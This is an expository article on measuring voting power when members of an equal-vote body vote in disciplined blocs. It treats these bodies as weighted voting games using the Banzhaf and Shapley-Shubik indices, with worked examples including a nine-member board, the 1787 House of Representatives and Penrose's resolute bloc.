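# Voting blocs as single players: equal-vote bodies treated as weighted voting games

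## Equal votes and the measurement of voting power

Voting power is a voter's capacity to affect the outcome of a vote through the voting rule itself, rather than through persuasion, money or rank. Political scientists and game theorists study it mostly in bodies whose votes are visibly unequal, such as shareholders' meetings, the Council of the European Union and the United States Electoral College. It can also be studied in bodies where every member has one vote, because members often vote in groups, by party, city, nationality or race. A group whose members always vote the same way acts as a single voter with several votes. If each group is treated as one such voter, the equal-vote body becomes a weighted one, in which some voters may have far more influence than others.

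Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that each state's representatives would vote together in the new House, giving the large states power out of proportion to their size. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, name him as the first person they know of who tried to measure voting power. They also checked his example, in which 65 representatives form thirteen state blocs of between one and ten votes, and a bill needs 33 votes to pass. They found that each bloc's power is almost exactly proportional to its size, so the House was a poor example for Martin to choose, though he was right that a bloc's share of power can differ from its share of votes.

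A board of nine members passes a proposal with five yes votes. Each member has one vote, and the rule treats them all alike. Now suppose that three members always vote together, three others always vote together, two more vote as a pair, and the ninth votes alone. The rule is the same and the ninth member's vote is still counted, but it can never change the result, however the other eight vote. Explaining how this happens, and what the other eight have gained or lost, requires a definition of power that depends on more than the number of votes each member has.

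### Games, quotas and blocs

The *quota* is the number of yes votes a proposal needs, which is 5 for the board. In the standard theory, each voter votes yes or no and cannot abstain.

A *simple game* consists of a set $N$ of voters and a function $v$ that specifies which sets of voters can pass a proposal by voting yes. If a set $S$ can, it is winning and $v(S)=1$; otherwise $v(S)=0$. The function must satisfy three conditions: a proposal fails if nobody votes yes, it passes if everybody does, and adding voters to a winning set keeps it winning. In a *weighted voting game*, each voter $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and a set wins if its weights add up to at least the quota $q$. Such a game is written $[q; w_1, \dots, w_n]$, so the board without groups is $[5; 1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1]$.

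Voters' weights are a poor guide to their power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can win together, but none can win alone, so the member with 15 per cent has the same power as the member with 48. The game is the same as $[2; 1,1,1]$.

In this literature, a *coalition* is any set of voters, whether or not they ever vote alike. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid the word as misleading, because in ordinary politics a coalition is an alliance. A *bloc* is a set of voters who always vote the same way and so count as one player. On the divided board, one member from each group of three makes a coalition, since we can ask what those two could do together. They are not a bloc, and they will never be the only two yes votes, because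 each votes with the rest of their group.

A voter is *critical* when their vote decides the outcome, given how the others have voted. A voter who is never critical is a *dummy*, and a voter without whom no coalition can win has a *veto*. In practice, even voters with positive weight can be dummies. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community used a rule that gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries' yes votes totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because their weights were all even. Felsenthal and Machover count 64 possible ways for the six countries to divide, and Luxembourg was critical in none of them.

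### Three ways to measure power

In the game $[3; 2,1,1]$, voter A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a coalition needs three votes to win. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. B and C together have only two votes, so A has a veto, but A cannot pass anything alone.

Calculating the probability that a voter is critical requires an assumption about how likely the various votes are. *Random voting* is the assumption that each voter independently votes yes or no with probability one half. It is usually defended as a way to represent the analyst's lack of information about how members will vote, as Gelman (2003) explains in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, although it is plainly false as a description of behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover add a constitutional reason. To find how much power the rule alone gives a voter, one must ignore everything else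 about the voters, including their opinions.

The *Banzhaf measure* of a voter is the probability that the voter is critical under random voting. There are $2^{n-1}$ ways for the other $n-1$ voters to vote, all equally likely. If $s_i$ is the number of them in which voter $i$ is critical, then

$$\text{Banzhaf measure of } i = \frac{s_i}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

B and C can vote in four ways between them. A's vote decides the outcome in every case except when both vote no, so A's measure is 3/4. B is critical in only one of the four ways A and C can vote, when A votes yes and C votes no, so B's measure is 1/4. C's measure is also 1/4.

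The British geneticist Lionel Penrose arrived at this quantity by asking, in 1946, how often a voter ends up on the winning side. Even a dummy does so half the time, by luck. Penrose therefore considered the excess over one half, and in 1952 he doubled it, which gives the probability of being critical. In the example, A is on the winning side in seven of eight divisions, so the excess is 3/8 and the probability of being critical is 3/4. Penrose's work attracted little notice. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, found the same idea independently in 1965, and the measure is usually named after him.

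Felsenthal and Machover also use a method from earlier work to put a price on voting power. Suppose an outsider will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows only the voting rule. In the game $[3; 2,1,1]$, the proposal passes in three of the eight possible divisions, so the outsider has an expected loss of £250,000. If the outsider could buy A's vote and cast it for the proposal, the chance of passage would rise to 3/4, giving an expected gain of £500,000. A's vote is therefore worth £750,000 to this buyer, or 3/4 of the million at stake. By the same calculation, B's vote is worth £250,000.

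The *Banzhaf index* rescales the measures so that they add up to 1:

$$\text{Banzhaf index of } i = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_n}.$$

A is critical three times, and B and C once each, so the indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. These are shares of power and no longer measure the total amount.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different quantity in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Line up the voters in some order and let them join the yes side one at a time. At some point the growing set turns from losing to winning, and the voter whose arrival turns it is *pivotal*. The *Shapley-Shubik index* of a voter is the share of all $n!$ orderings in which that voter is pivotal. If $i$ is critical when exactly the members of $S$ have joined before, then those members can have arrived in $|S|!$ orders, and the voters still to come can follow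 in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. Hence

$$\text{Shapley-Shubik index of } i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ that lose without $i$ and win with $i$. The six orderings of the example are ABC, ACB, BAC, CAB, BCA and CBA. B is pivotal in the first, C in the second, and A in the other four.

| Voter | Weight | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
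|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Total | 4 | 5/4 | 1 | 1 |

A has half of the votes and well over half of the power on either index. The two indices give A different shares because the Banzhaf count weights all of A's critical positions equally, while the count of orderings gives more weight to the one in which B and C have both already joined. The difference is often small, and Napel notes that in a weighted voting game the two indices can never rank a pair of voters in opposite orders.

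### The body without blocs

When every member has one vote and all vote separately, swapping any two members leaves the game unchanged. All members therefore have equal power, whichever of the three quantities one uses. Both indices equal $1/n$, since $n$ equal shares must add up to 1. The Banzhaf measure takes slightly more work. A member is critical when exactly $q-1$ of the others vote yes, which can happen in $\binom{n-1}{q-1}$ ways, a count that Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, state for any game with equal weights. Each member's measure is thus

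$$\binom{n-1}{q-1} \Big/ 2^{\,n-1}.$$

On the nine-member board, a member is critical when the other eight split four to four. This happens in 70 of the 256 ways those eight can vote, or about 0.273 of them. This share is the baseline for measuring the effects of blocs on the board.

The probability that a member is critical also depends on the quota. If the nine members needed six yes votes, each would be critical with probability 56/256, or about 0.219. If they needed all nine, the probability would be 1/256. The two indices would be 1/9 in both cases, although each member surely has less influence when all nine must agree.

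Size matters too, and in a less obvious way than one might guess. Let $n = 2k+1$ with simple majority, so that a member is critical when the other $2k$ members are evenly split. The probability of that is $\binom{2k}{k}/2^{2k}$. Stirling's formula replaces each factorial $m!$ by $\sqrt{2\pi m}\,(m/e)^m$. After the substitution nearly everything cancels and what remains is $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$, or, since $k$ is close to $n/2$,

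$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

the approximation that Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, use. The reason for the square root is that the number of yes votes in a random vote typically strays from one half of the body by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The chance of an exact tie among the others shrinks at the same rate. A body has to become about four times as large before each member's influence halves.

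| Members | Quota | Banzhaf measure of each | Sum over all members | Either index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.273 | 2.46 | 1/9 |
| 25 | 13 | 0.161 | 4.03 | 1/25 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.080 | 8.04 | 1/101 |

### Influence, or a share of a prize

Several members can be critical in the same vote, so the Banzhaf measures in the table need not add up to a fixed total that larger committees divide into smaller shares. When the board votes five to four, each of the five members on the winning side could have reversed the result; when it votes six to three, no single member could have. Under random voting, a five-four split in either direction has probability 252/512, and five times that is 2.46. The sum of the measures is the expected number of critical members, which depends on the voting rule. Gelman gives the example of a committee that draws one member by lot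 and lets that member decide. This rule treats all members equally, but on a nine-member committee it gives each a power of 1/9, or 0.111, well under half of what majority voting gives them.

Every ordering of the voters, in contrast, contains exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' Shapley-Shubik indices add up to 1 under every rule. This fits Shapley and Shubik's treatment of voting as a game in which the members of a winning coalition divide a fixed prize, with the index estimating each player's expected share. Felsenthal and Machover (in work with other authors from 1998) distinguished *I-power*, a voter's influence over whether proposals pass, from *P-power*, a voter's expected share of a prize. The Banzhaf measure is a measure of I-power, and the Shapley-Shubik index is a measure of P-power. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), a study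 of voting in the EU Council, still uses this classification.

The appropriate idea depends on what the body decides. A cabinet sharing out ministries, or a party convention whose nominee will have jobs to hand out, has a prize, and those who lose the vote get none of it. Most votes have no such prize. If a board closes a school, the school closes for members who voted no as well as for those who voted yes. The sociologist James Coleman made this objection to the Shapley-Shubik index in 1971. He wrote that the usual problem was one of "controlling the action of the collectivity", and that the consequences of an action are not spoils that the winners can divide as they like.

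In a body of three voters, each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity. Measured as a share of a prize, each voter's power is 1/3 under both rules, so someone who looked only at shares would conclude that changing the rule made no difference to anyone.

The Banzhaf index has caused more trouble than either of the others because it comes from a measure of influence but looks like a division of a prize. Felsenthal and Machover admit that they misused it in earlier work. As a warning, they compare $[3; 1,1,1,0]$ with $[3; 1,1,1,1]$. When the fourth voter acquires a vote, the first voter's probability of being critical rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because there are now more ways to find two allies. The first voter's index nevertheless falls from 1/3 to 1/4, which looks like a loss of influence.

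The two ideas are less distinct than their labels suggest. In 1977 Philip Straffin derived the Shapley-Shubik index as a probability of being critical, without assuming any prize. Suppose that all voters say yes with the same probability $p$, which is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In $[3; 2,1,1]$, B is critical when A says yes and C says no, which has probability $p(1-p)$. Averaged over all values of $p$, this is 1/6, B's Shapley-Shubik index. On this reading the index also measures influence, among voters whose opinions tend to move together. Felsenthal and Machover reply that it then no longer measures what the rule alone confers, because it treats the voters as something like clones. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, establish when a related reading holds. If the members vote yes or no in a random order, the index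 equals the probability of casting the vote that settles the outcome either way, provided that the chance of any pattern of votes depends only on how many members say yes and not on who they are, a condition that fails when members vote in blocs.

A more basic complaint is about measuring power by whether a vote is critical. If three voters under majority rule all vote yes, no single vote is decisive, yet together they pass the proposal. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) builds an alternative measure that gives credit for such partial contributions. The complaint is strong when the question is who brought about a result, but weaker when the question is what difference a member's vote can be expected to make, which is what the ninth member of the board would want to know.

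A little empirical evidence also favours the Banzhaf index. Dennis Leech studied companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. Felsenthal and Machover report that the Banzhaf index matched expert judgement of the large shareholders' real power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, cites Leech's work in advising against the Shapley-Shubik index for bodies with this structure. Shareholders are a special case, so this evidence doesn't settle the general question. But for an equal-vote body whose decisions bind everyone, influence is the natural thing to measure. A member's share of power can grow while its influence falls, so a member who wants to know whether a bloc has helped or hurt should compare Banzhaf measures before and after.

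## Replacing members with blocs

The nine members of the board can vote yes or no in $2^9 = 512$ ways. If they form groups of four, three and two, and each group always votes together, only eight of these can occur, one for each combination of yes and no from the three groups. Replacing members with blocs means applying the same voting rule to only those eight cases.

### The bloc game

Take an equal-vote body with $n$ members and quota $q$, and divide the members into blocs $B_1, \dots, B_m$ so that each member belongs to exactly one. A member who votes alone forms a bloc of one. The *bloc game* has the $m$ blocs as its players. A set $R$ of blocs wins if its members could together pass a proposal in the original body, that is, if

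$$\Big|\bigcup_{k \in R} B_k\Big| \ge q.$$

The technical literature calls this the *quotient game*. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) defines it for every simple game, whether or not the votes are equal. A set of groups wins when all their members together would win in the original game. The paper takes the idea from Guillermo Owen, who in 1977 modelled voting as bargaining on two levels, between groups, which the quotient game describes, and inside each group.

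For an equal-vote body, the bloc game is always a weighted voting game, and the weights are the sizes of the blocs. Write $b_k$ for the number of members in $B_k$. The proof takes two lines:

1. No member belongs to two blocs, so the blocs in $R$ have $\sum_{k \in R} b_k$ members between them.
2. Hence $R$ wins exactly when $\sum_{k \in R} b_k \ge q$, which is the rule of the game $[q; b_1, \dots, b_m]$.

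One can also build the bloc game one bloc at a time. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, replace the members of a coalition with a single new voter whose weight is the sum of theirs. The quota and all other weights stay the same. Repeating this for each group gives the same game in any order, because only the sums matter. Machover and Terrington (2014), in *Mathematical Structures of Simple Voting Games*, treat bloc formation as one of the basic operations on simple games. They show that it is a special case of composition, in which a decision rule fills each seat of a larger body. To form a bloc, one fills each of its members' seats with the same rule, which copies the bloc's vote.

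Conversely, every weighted voting game with positive whole-number weights is the bloc game of some equal-vote body. For the game $[q; w_1, \dots, w_m]$, we can take a body of $w_1 + \cdots + w_m$ members with one vote each and quota $q$, and divide it into blocs of sizes $w_1, \dots, w_m$. By the proof above, the bloc game of this body is the original game.

Weights of zero need more care, since a bloc must have at least one member. If $z$ voters have weight zero, one can multiply the quota and all the other weights by $z+1$, and give each of these voters a weight of 1. Any set of other voters that fell short of the quota before now falls short by at least $z+1$, so the $z$ extra votes cannot make up the difference, and the same sets win as before. If some weights are fractions, multiplying all the weights and the quota by a common denominator makes them whole numbers.

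So anything proved about weighted voting is also true of equal voters in blocs. The old Council of Ministers has the same structure as a committee of seventeen equal members in which twelve must agree and Luxembourg is the only member who votes alone. The United Nations Security Council is a less obvious case because its rule has no explicit weights. A resolution needs nine yes votes out of fifteen, and each of the five permanent members can veto it. Napel points out that, abstentions aside, this is the game $[39; 7,7,7,7,7,1,\dots,1]$ with ten ones. It is therefore equivalent to a body of 45 equal members in which 39 must agree, with five disciplined blocs of seven and ten independent members. If any one of the blocs votes no, at most 38 members can vote yes, so each bloc has a veto.

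Some voting rules cannot be produced by dividing an equal-vote body into blocs, because they are not weighted games. In a rule equivalent to an example Napel gives, six voters form three pairs, AB, CD and EF, and a proposal passes if both members of at least one pair support it. Under this rule AB and CD win, while AC and BD lose. If the rule had weights and a quota $q$, AB and CD would together weigh at least $2q$, and AC and BD would together weigh less than $2q$. But both totals are the combined weight of A, B, C and D, so no such weights exist.

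### The nine-member board

On the board, $n = 9$ and $q = 5$. Applying random voting to the blocs instead of the members gives each bloc's Banzhaf measure. This is the power of the bloc as a whole, not the influence of any one person inside it.

Suppose the blocs have 4, 3 and 2 members. No bloc has the five votes needed to win, but any two together do, since even the smaller two have $3 + 2 = 5$. Each bloc is critical when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways those two can vote. Each therefore has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, so the bloc of two has as much power as the bloc of four.

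With blocs of 5, 2 and 2, the bloc of five can pass or defeat any proposal without help, which makes it a *dictator*. Aziz and Paterson state that a voter is a dictator when its weight reaches the quota and the combined weight of all the others does not. The Banzhaf measures are 1, 0 and 0, so the votes of the four members in the smaller blocs never affect the outcome.

When nine members form blocs of 3, 3, 2 and 1, the ninth member, who votes alone, is powerless. That member's vote matters only if the other three blocs cast exactly four yes votes, but they can cast only 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 or 8. Any two of these three blocs can pass a proposal, so each has a measure of 1/2, and the ninth member has a measure of 0.

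With blocs of 3, 2, 2 and 2, the bloc of three needs only one of the pairs to win, and the pairs can win without it only if all three agree. The bloc of three is therefore critical unless the pairs are unanimous. They are split in six of the eight ways they can vote, so its measure is 3/4. A pair is critical only when both other pairs vote the opposite way from the bloc of three. This happens in two of the eight ways the other blocs can vote, so the pair's measure is 1/4.

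A bloc's power depends on how everyone else is grouped as well as on its own size. For example, one member can turn $[5; 3,3,2,1]$ into $[5; 3,2,2,2]$ by leaving a bloc of three and joining the member who votes alone. The power of the bloc that this member leaves falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the power of the bloc that grows from one member to two rises from 0 to 1/4. The other two blocs keep the same members, but the power of the remaining bloc of three rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the power of the original pair falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

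Many different divisions lead to the same game. If we look only at bloc sizes, nine members can form three blocs in seven ways and four blocs in six ways. These thirteen divisions give the following results.

| Bloc sizes | Sets of blocs that win | Banzhaf measures, largest bloc first |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3; 4, 3, 2; 4, 4, 1 | Any two blocs | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 5, 2, 2; 5, 3, 1; 6, 2, 1; 7, 1, 1 | Any set with the largest bloc | 1, 0, 0 |
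| 3, 3, 2, 1 | Any two of the three largest | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2; 4, 2, 2, 1; 4, 3, 1, 1 | The largest with any other, or all the others | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1; 6, 1, 1, 1 | Any set with the largest bloc | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

A member who votes alone is a dummy, with no voting power, when the bloc sizes are 3, 3, 2 and 1, but has as much power as a bloc of four when the sizes are 4, 4 and 1. When they are 4, 3, 1 and 1, the bloc of three has no more power than either member who votes alone.

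### Why three blocs are so often equal

In the table, three blocs have equal power whenever none of them has five members. More generally, in any body with an odd number of members and simple majority rule, three blocs have equal power if none has a majority. Let $n = 2k+1$, so that $q = k+1$, and suppose that no bloc has more than $k$ members. No bloc can win alone, but any two can win together, because they contain everyone except the third and so have at least $(2k+1) - k = k+1$ members. The game is therefore $[2; 1,1,1]$, and each bloc has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 and an index of 1/3. In a parliament of 101 members, parties of 50, 50 and 1 have the same power as parties of 34, 34 and 33.

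If one bloc has a majority, it is a dictator. An odd-sized body with three blocs and simple majority rule can therefore become one of just two games, and which one depends only on whether any bloc has a majority.

In a body with an even number of members, a bloc can have exactly half of the votes. A ten-member body needs six yes votes for a simple majority. If the blocs have 5, 3 and 2 members, the two smaller ones have only five votes together, so they can't pass anything without the largest bloc, which therefore has a veto. Its measure is 3/4, and each smaller bloc's is 1/4. Three blocs in an even-sized body are equally powerful only if each has less than half of the members.

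### Raising the quota

Members who vote separately have equal power at every quota, but whether blocs of different sizes have equal power can depend on the quota.

Suppose the board keeps its blocs of four, three and two but requires six yes votes. The blocs of three and two can no longer pass a proposal with their five votes. Nothing passes without the bloc of four, so it has gained a veto, and it can still win with either of the others. It is critical unless both of the others vote no, which gives it a measure of 3/4. Each of the others is critical only when the bloc of four votes yes and the remaining bloc votes no, so each has a measure of 1/4.

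| Quota | What it takes to pass a proposal | Bloc of 4 | Bloc of 3 | Bloc of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two blocs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6 | The bloc of 4 and one other | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 7 | The blocs of 4 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | All three blocs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

As the quota rises from 5 to 8, the measure of the smallest bloc falls from 1/2 to 0 and then recovers to 1/4. At a quota of 7 its support never changes the outcome, while at 8 it has a veto like the others. In general, a bloc of size $b$ has a veto when the remaining $n - b$ members are too few to reach the quota. A higher quota therefore gives smaller blocs a veto, which can help or hurt any particular bloc, depending on which other blocs gain a veto at the same time.

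Changing the quota by one vote in a hundred can have as large an effect. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, considers three voters with 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes. All three have equal power when the quota is 51 per cent. When it is 52 per cent, the voter with 2 per cent has no power, because 49 and 2 make only 51.

### One membership, several games

Members can be grouped into blocs in more than one way. Suppose the nine people on the board come from three countries, belong to four parties, and include five women and four men. One of the women might be in a bloc of one if we group members by party, a bloc of two if we group them by country, and a bloc of five if we group them by sex.

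| Division of the board | Bloc sizes | Size of her bloc | Banzhaf measure of her bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Party | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sex | 5, 4 | 5 | 1 |

Her bloc is one of three equals, a dummy or a dictator, depending on how the members are grouped. Grouping by sex was bound to produce a dictator, because when an odd-sized body splits into two blocs, one of them must have a majority. All three games follow correctly from the same nine members and quota of five, so the voting rule gives no reason to prefer any of them. Choosing among them requires evidence from real votes about who votes with whom.

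The three divisions are alternatives and can't all be used at once. If A always votes with B, and B always votes with C, then A always votes with C. So if the members of each party always vote together, and so do the members of each nationality, then everyone connected by a chain of shared parties and nationalities belongs to a single bloc. In a mixed body, that may well be everyone. Members can also be divided too finely. Two factions of a party that never disagree are one bloc of the party's full size, and treating them as two players wrongly implies that they vote independently.

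Even if members are divided into the right blocs, the members of each bloc must always vote together. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) makes this absolute party discipline a condition of treating a parliament as a weighted game.

### Computing power with many blocs

With three or four blocs, one can list the possible votes by hand, but with forty, there are $2^{39}$ (about 550 billion) ways for the blocs other than a given one to vote. *Generating functions* avoid this listing by counting together all the combinations of votes that have the same total weight.

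To find the power of bloc $i$, write down a factor $1 + x^{b_k}$ for every other bloc $k$, and multiply the factors together:

$$f_i(x) = \prod_{k \ne i} \left(1 + x^{b_k}\right).$$

In each factor, the 1 stands for a no vote and $x^{b_k}$ for $b_k$ yes votes. Multiplying powers of $x$ adds their exponents, so the coefficient of $x^t$ in the product is the number of ways in which the other blocs can cast exactly $t$ yes votes. Bloc $i$ is critical when those yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than $b_i$, which means that $t$ lies between $q - b_i$ and $q - 1$. Writing $[x^t] f_i$ for the coefficient of $x^t$, we get

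$$\text{Banzhaf measure of } i = \frac{1}{2^{\,m-1}} \sum_{t = q - b_i}^{q-1} [x^t] f_i(x).$$

For the bloc of three in $[5; 3,2,2,2]$, the product is

$$(1 + x^2)^3 = 1 + 3x^2 + 3x^4 + x^6.$$

The exponents that count are 2, 3 and 4. Their coefficients are 3, 0 and 3, which add up to 6, and 6/8 is the 3/4 found before. For the loner in $[5; 3,3,2,1]$, the product is

$$(1 + x^3)^2(1 + x^2) = 1 + x^2 + 2x^3 + 2x^5 + x^6 + x^8.$$

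Only the coefficient of $x^4$ counts for a loner, and there is no such term.

Aziz and Paterson credit Steven Brams and Paul Affuso with this 1976 formula for the Banzhaf count. The general method is older. Napel writes that Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley first used it in 1962 for the United States Electoral College, after earlier estimating the voters' power from random samples. The Shapley-Shubik index requires a second variable $y$, because the weight it gives to a critical position depends on how many blocs have already joined. Each factor becomes $1 + y x^{b_k}$, so the exponent of $y$ counts the blocs that vote yes.

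Aziz and Paterson cite a proof that even finding out whether a voter in a weighted voting game is a dummy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every game. The difficulty comes from games with enormous weights. In a bloc game the weights are head counts that add up to $n$, so the product has at most $n+1$ coefficients. Multiplying it by another factor $1 + x^b$ means adding the list of coefficients to a copy of itself shifted by $b$ places. For a parliament of 600 members in forty blocs, computing the whole product takes about 24,000 additions.

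In *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, Kakimura and Terai (2025) speed up the calculation by multiplying all the voters' factors together once and then dividing out each voter's own factor. With the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique for multiplying long polynomials, they find the Banzhaf values of all $m$ voters in a time that grows like $m + q \log q$, compared with $mq$ for earlier methods. They divide by $2^m$ instead of $2^{m-1}$, so their values are half of the Banzhaf measures here.

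### Luther Martin's thirteen delegations

The first known use of the bloc game, Luther Martin's argument about the House of Representatives, makes a good larger example. The Constitution laid down how many members each state would have at first, in a clause that the Heritage Foundation's *Allocation of Representatives* reproduces. Virginia had ten seats and Delaware one. With each state's members as one bloc, the House becomes the game

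$$[33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1].$$

In *Genuine Information V*, published in January 1788, Martin compared Virginia, which had ten seats, with four smaller states that had ten between them: Delaware, Connecticut, Rhode Island and New Hampshire. He argued that ten votes in one bloc were worth more than ten split among four, because the Virginians would move as "one solid and compact body", while the members from the four states had different interests and would agree less often.

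He then offered what he called a mathematical proof. By his count, Virginia could join with four other states and outvote the remaining eight in 64 different ways, while Delaware could do this in only two. He concluded that Virginia had 32 times Delaware's chance of carrying a measure, though it had only ten times as many members. His count for Delaware is right, but the correct number for Virginia is 69. More seriously, he considered only winning sides of exactly five states. Five states can reach 33 votes only if several of them are large, and in those cases a single-member delegation is least likely to be of use.

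The generating function covers winning sides of every size. For Virginia, the coefficients of $x^{23}$ to $x^{32}$ add up to 1,716, out of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways for the other twelve states to vote. For Delaware, the coefficient of $x^{32}$ is 160. Virginia would have had 10.7 times Delaware's power, so Martin was right that the ratio was more than ten. The same calculation for the other states gives the following table.

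| States | Seats of each | Share of seats | Times critical, of 4,096 | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 10 | 15.4% | 1,716 | 0.419 | 16.3% |
| Massachusetts, Pennsylvania | 8 | 12.3% | 1,304 | 0.318 | 12.4% |
| Maryland, New York | 6 | 9.2% | 968 | 0.236 | 9.2% |
| Connecticut, North Carolina, South Carolina | 5 | 7.7% | 792 | 0.193 | 7.5% |
| New Jersey | 4 | 6.2% | 620 | 0.151 | 5.9% |
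| Georgia, New Hampshire | 3 | 4.6% | 460 | 0.112 | 4.4% |
| Delaware, Rhode Island | 1 | 1.5% | 160 | 0.039 | 1.5% |

No state's share of power differs from its share of seats by more than one percentage point. Felsenthal and Machover found this near-proportionality, and *Martin Voting Power Index*, a short account of Martin's argument, reaches the same conclusion.

Another of Martin's arguments is sounder. Under the Articles of Confederation, each of the thirteen states had one vote, and by his account seven had to agree before a measure could pass. He denied that a state with one thirteenth of the seats in the new House would have as much influence as it had under the Articles. In the old equal-vote body, with a quota of 7, each state was critical with probability $\binom{12}{6}/2^{12} = 924/4{,}096$, or 0.226. A state with one thirteenth of the 65 House seats, which is five, would have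 been critical with probability 0.193, so he was right. His own state of Maryland, however, had six seats and would have gained slightly, with a probability of 0.236.

Power followed seats closely among the thirteen delegations, but on the nine-member board blocs of 4, 3 and 2 have equal power. Lionel Penrose stated in 1952 that, if the quota is half of the total weight and the number of voters keeps growing, the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights. Leech reports that this has been proved only for certain cases and has known exceptions. He argues that it depends on how widely the weight is spread, rather than simply on the number of voters. He measures the spread with the Laakso-Taagepera index, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the voters' shares of the weight. For $m$ equal voters the index is $m$, and it falls as the weight becomes more concentrated.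 It is 10.3 for the thirteen delegations and 2.8 for the board's three blocs. With many blocs of moderate size, the possible totals lie close together, so one more seat nearly always adds a little power. With three blocs there are few possible totals, so one more seat usually adds no power but occasionally adds a great deal.

Martin's state blocs never formed in the House. William Riker, the political scientist who drew attention to Martin's argument in 1986 and called it "the first power index", observed that party, region and economic interest divided the members far more than their states did. Martin had still analysed division by state correctly enough to raise a real question about it. The states did soon begin to cast their electoral votes for President in blocs, and the Electoral College became one of the main subjects of voting power analysis.

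## One disciplined minority among members who vote separately

Suppose that three members of a nine-member board always vote together and the other six vote separately. The bloc game is $[5; 3,1,1,1,1,1,1]$. The three decide the outcome whenever two, three or four of the six vote yes, which happens in $15 + 20 + 15 = 50$ of the 64 ways those six can vote. The bloc's Banzhaf measure is therefore 50/64, or 0.78, although it has only a third of the votes. In larger bodies, a bloc can have this much power with a much smaller share of the votes.

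### Penrose's resolute bloc

Lionel Penrose analysed this situation in 1946. According to Felsenthal and Machover, he set a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together, against an "indifferent" group, whose members vote at random. He returned to the subject in a short book, *On the objective study of crowd behaviour* (1952), where he used the doubled measure of power, which equals the probability of being critical. A bloc with a power of 0.78 on this measure gets its way in 89 per cent of decisions.

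Penrose also gave an approximation for the power of a bloc in a large crowd. Let the bloc have $b$ members and let $n$ others vote at random, under simple majority. Suppose that $n + b$ is odd, so that ties cannot occur and the quota is $(n+b+1)/2$. The approximation then takes four steps:

1. The bloc is critical when the number of yes votes among the others lies between $(n-b+1)/2$ and $(n+b-1)/2$. This range is centred on $n/2$.
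2. Under random voting, the number of yes votes has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$. For large $n$ it closely follows the normal distribution.
3. Because votes come in whole numbers and the normal curve is continuous, one extends the range by half a vote at each end. It then runs from $b/2$ below the mean to $b/2$ above it.
4. Dividing $b/2$ by the standard deviation gives $r = b/\sqrt{n}$.

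If $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a given number, the result is

$$\text{power of the bloc} \approx \Phi(r) - \Phi(-r) = 2\Phi(r) - 1, \qquad r = \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In Penrose's examples, a bloc of 3 among 9 random voters and a bloc of 10 among 100 each have about 70 per cent power. Both have $r = 1$, for which the formula gives 0.683. His third example, a bloc of 300 among 10,000, has almost complete control. It has $r = 3$, for which the formula gives 0.997.

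In the smallest example, a bloc of three and nine other members make twelve voters, so a proposal needs seven votes. The bloc is critical when four, five or six of the nine vote yes, which happens in $126 + 126 + 84 = 336$ of 512 cases, or 0.656. The formula is too high by nearly three percentage points, and "about 70 per cent" by more than four. Most of the error arises because the total is even, so the range from four to six is not centred on the average of 4.5 yes votes. For the bloc of 10 among 100, the exact figure is 0.680. On the nine-member board, where the total is odd, $r = 3/\sqrt{6}$ and the formula gives 0.779, against the exact 0.781.

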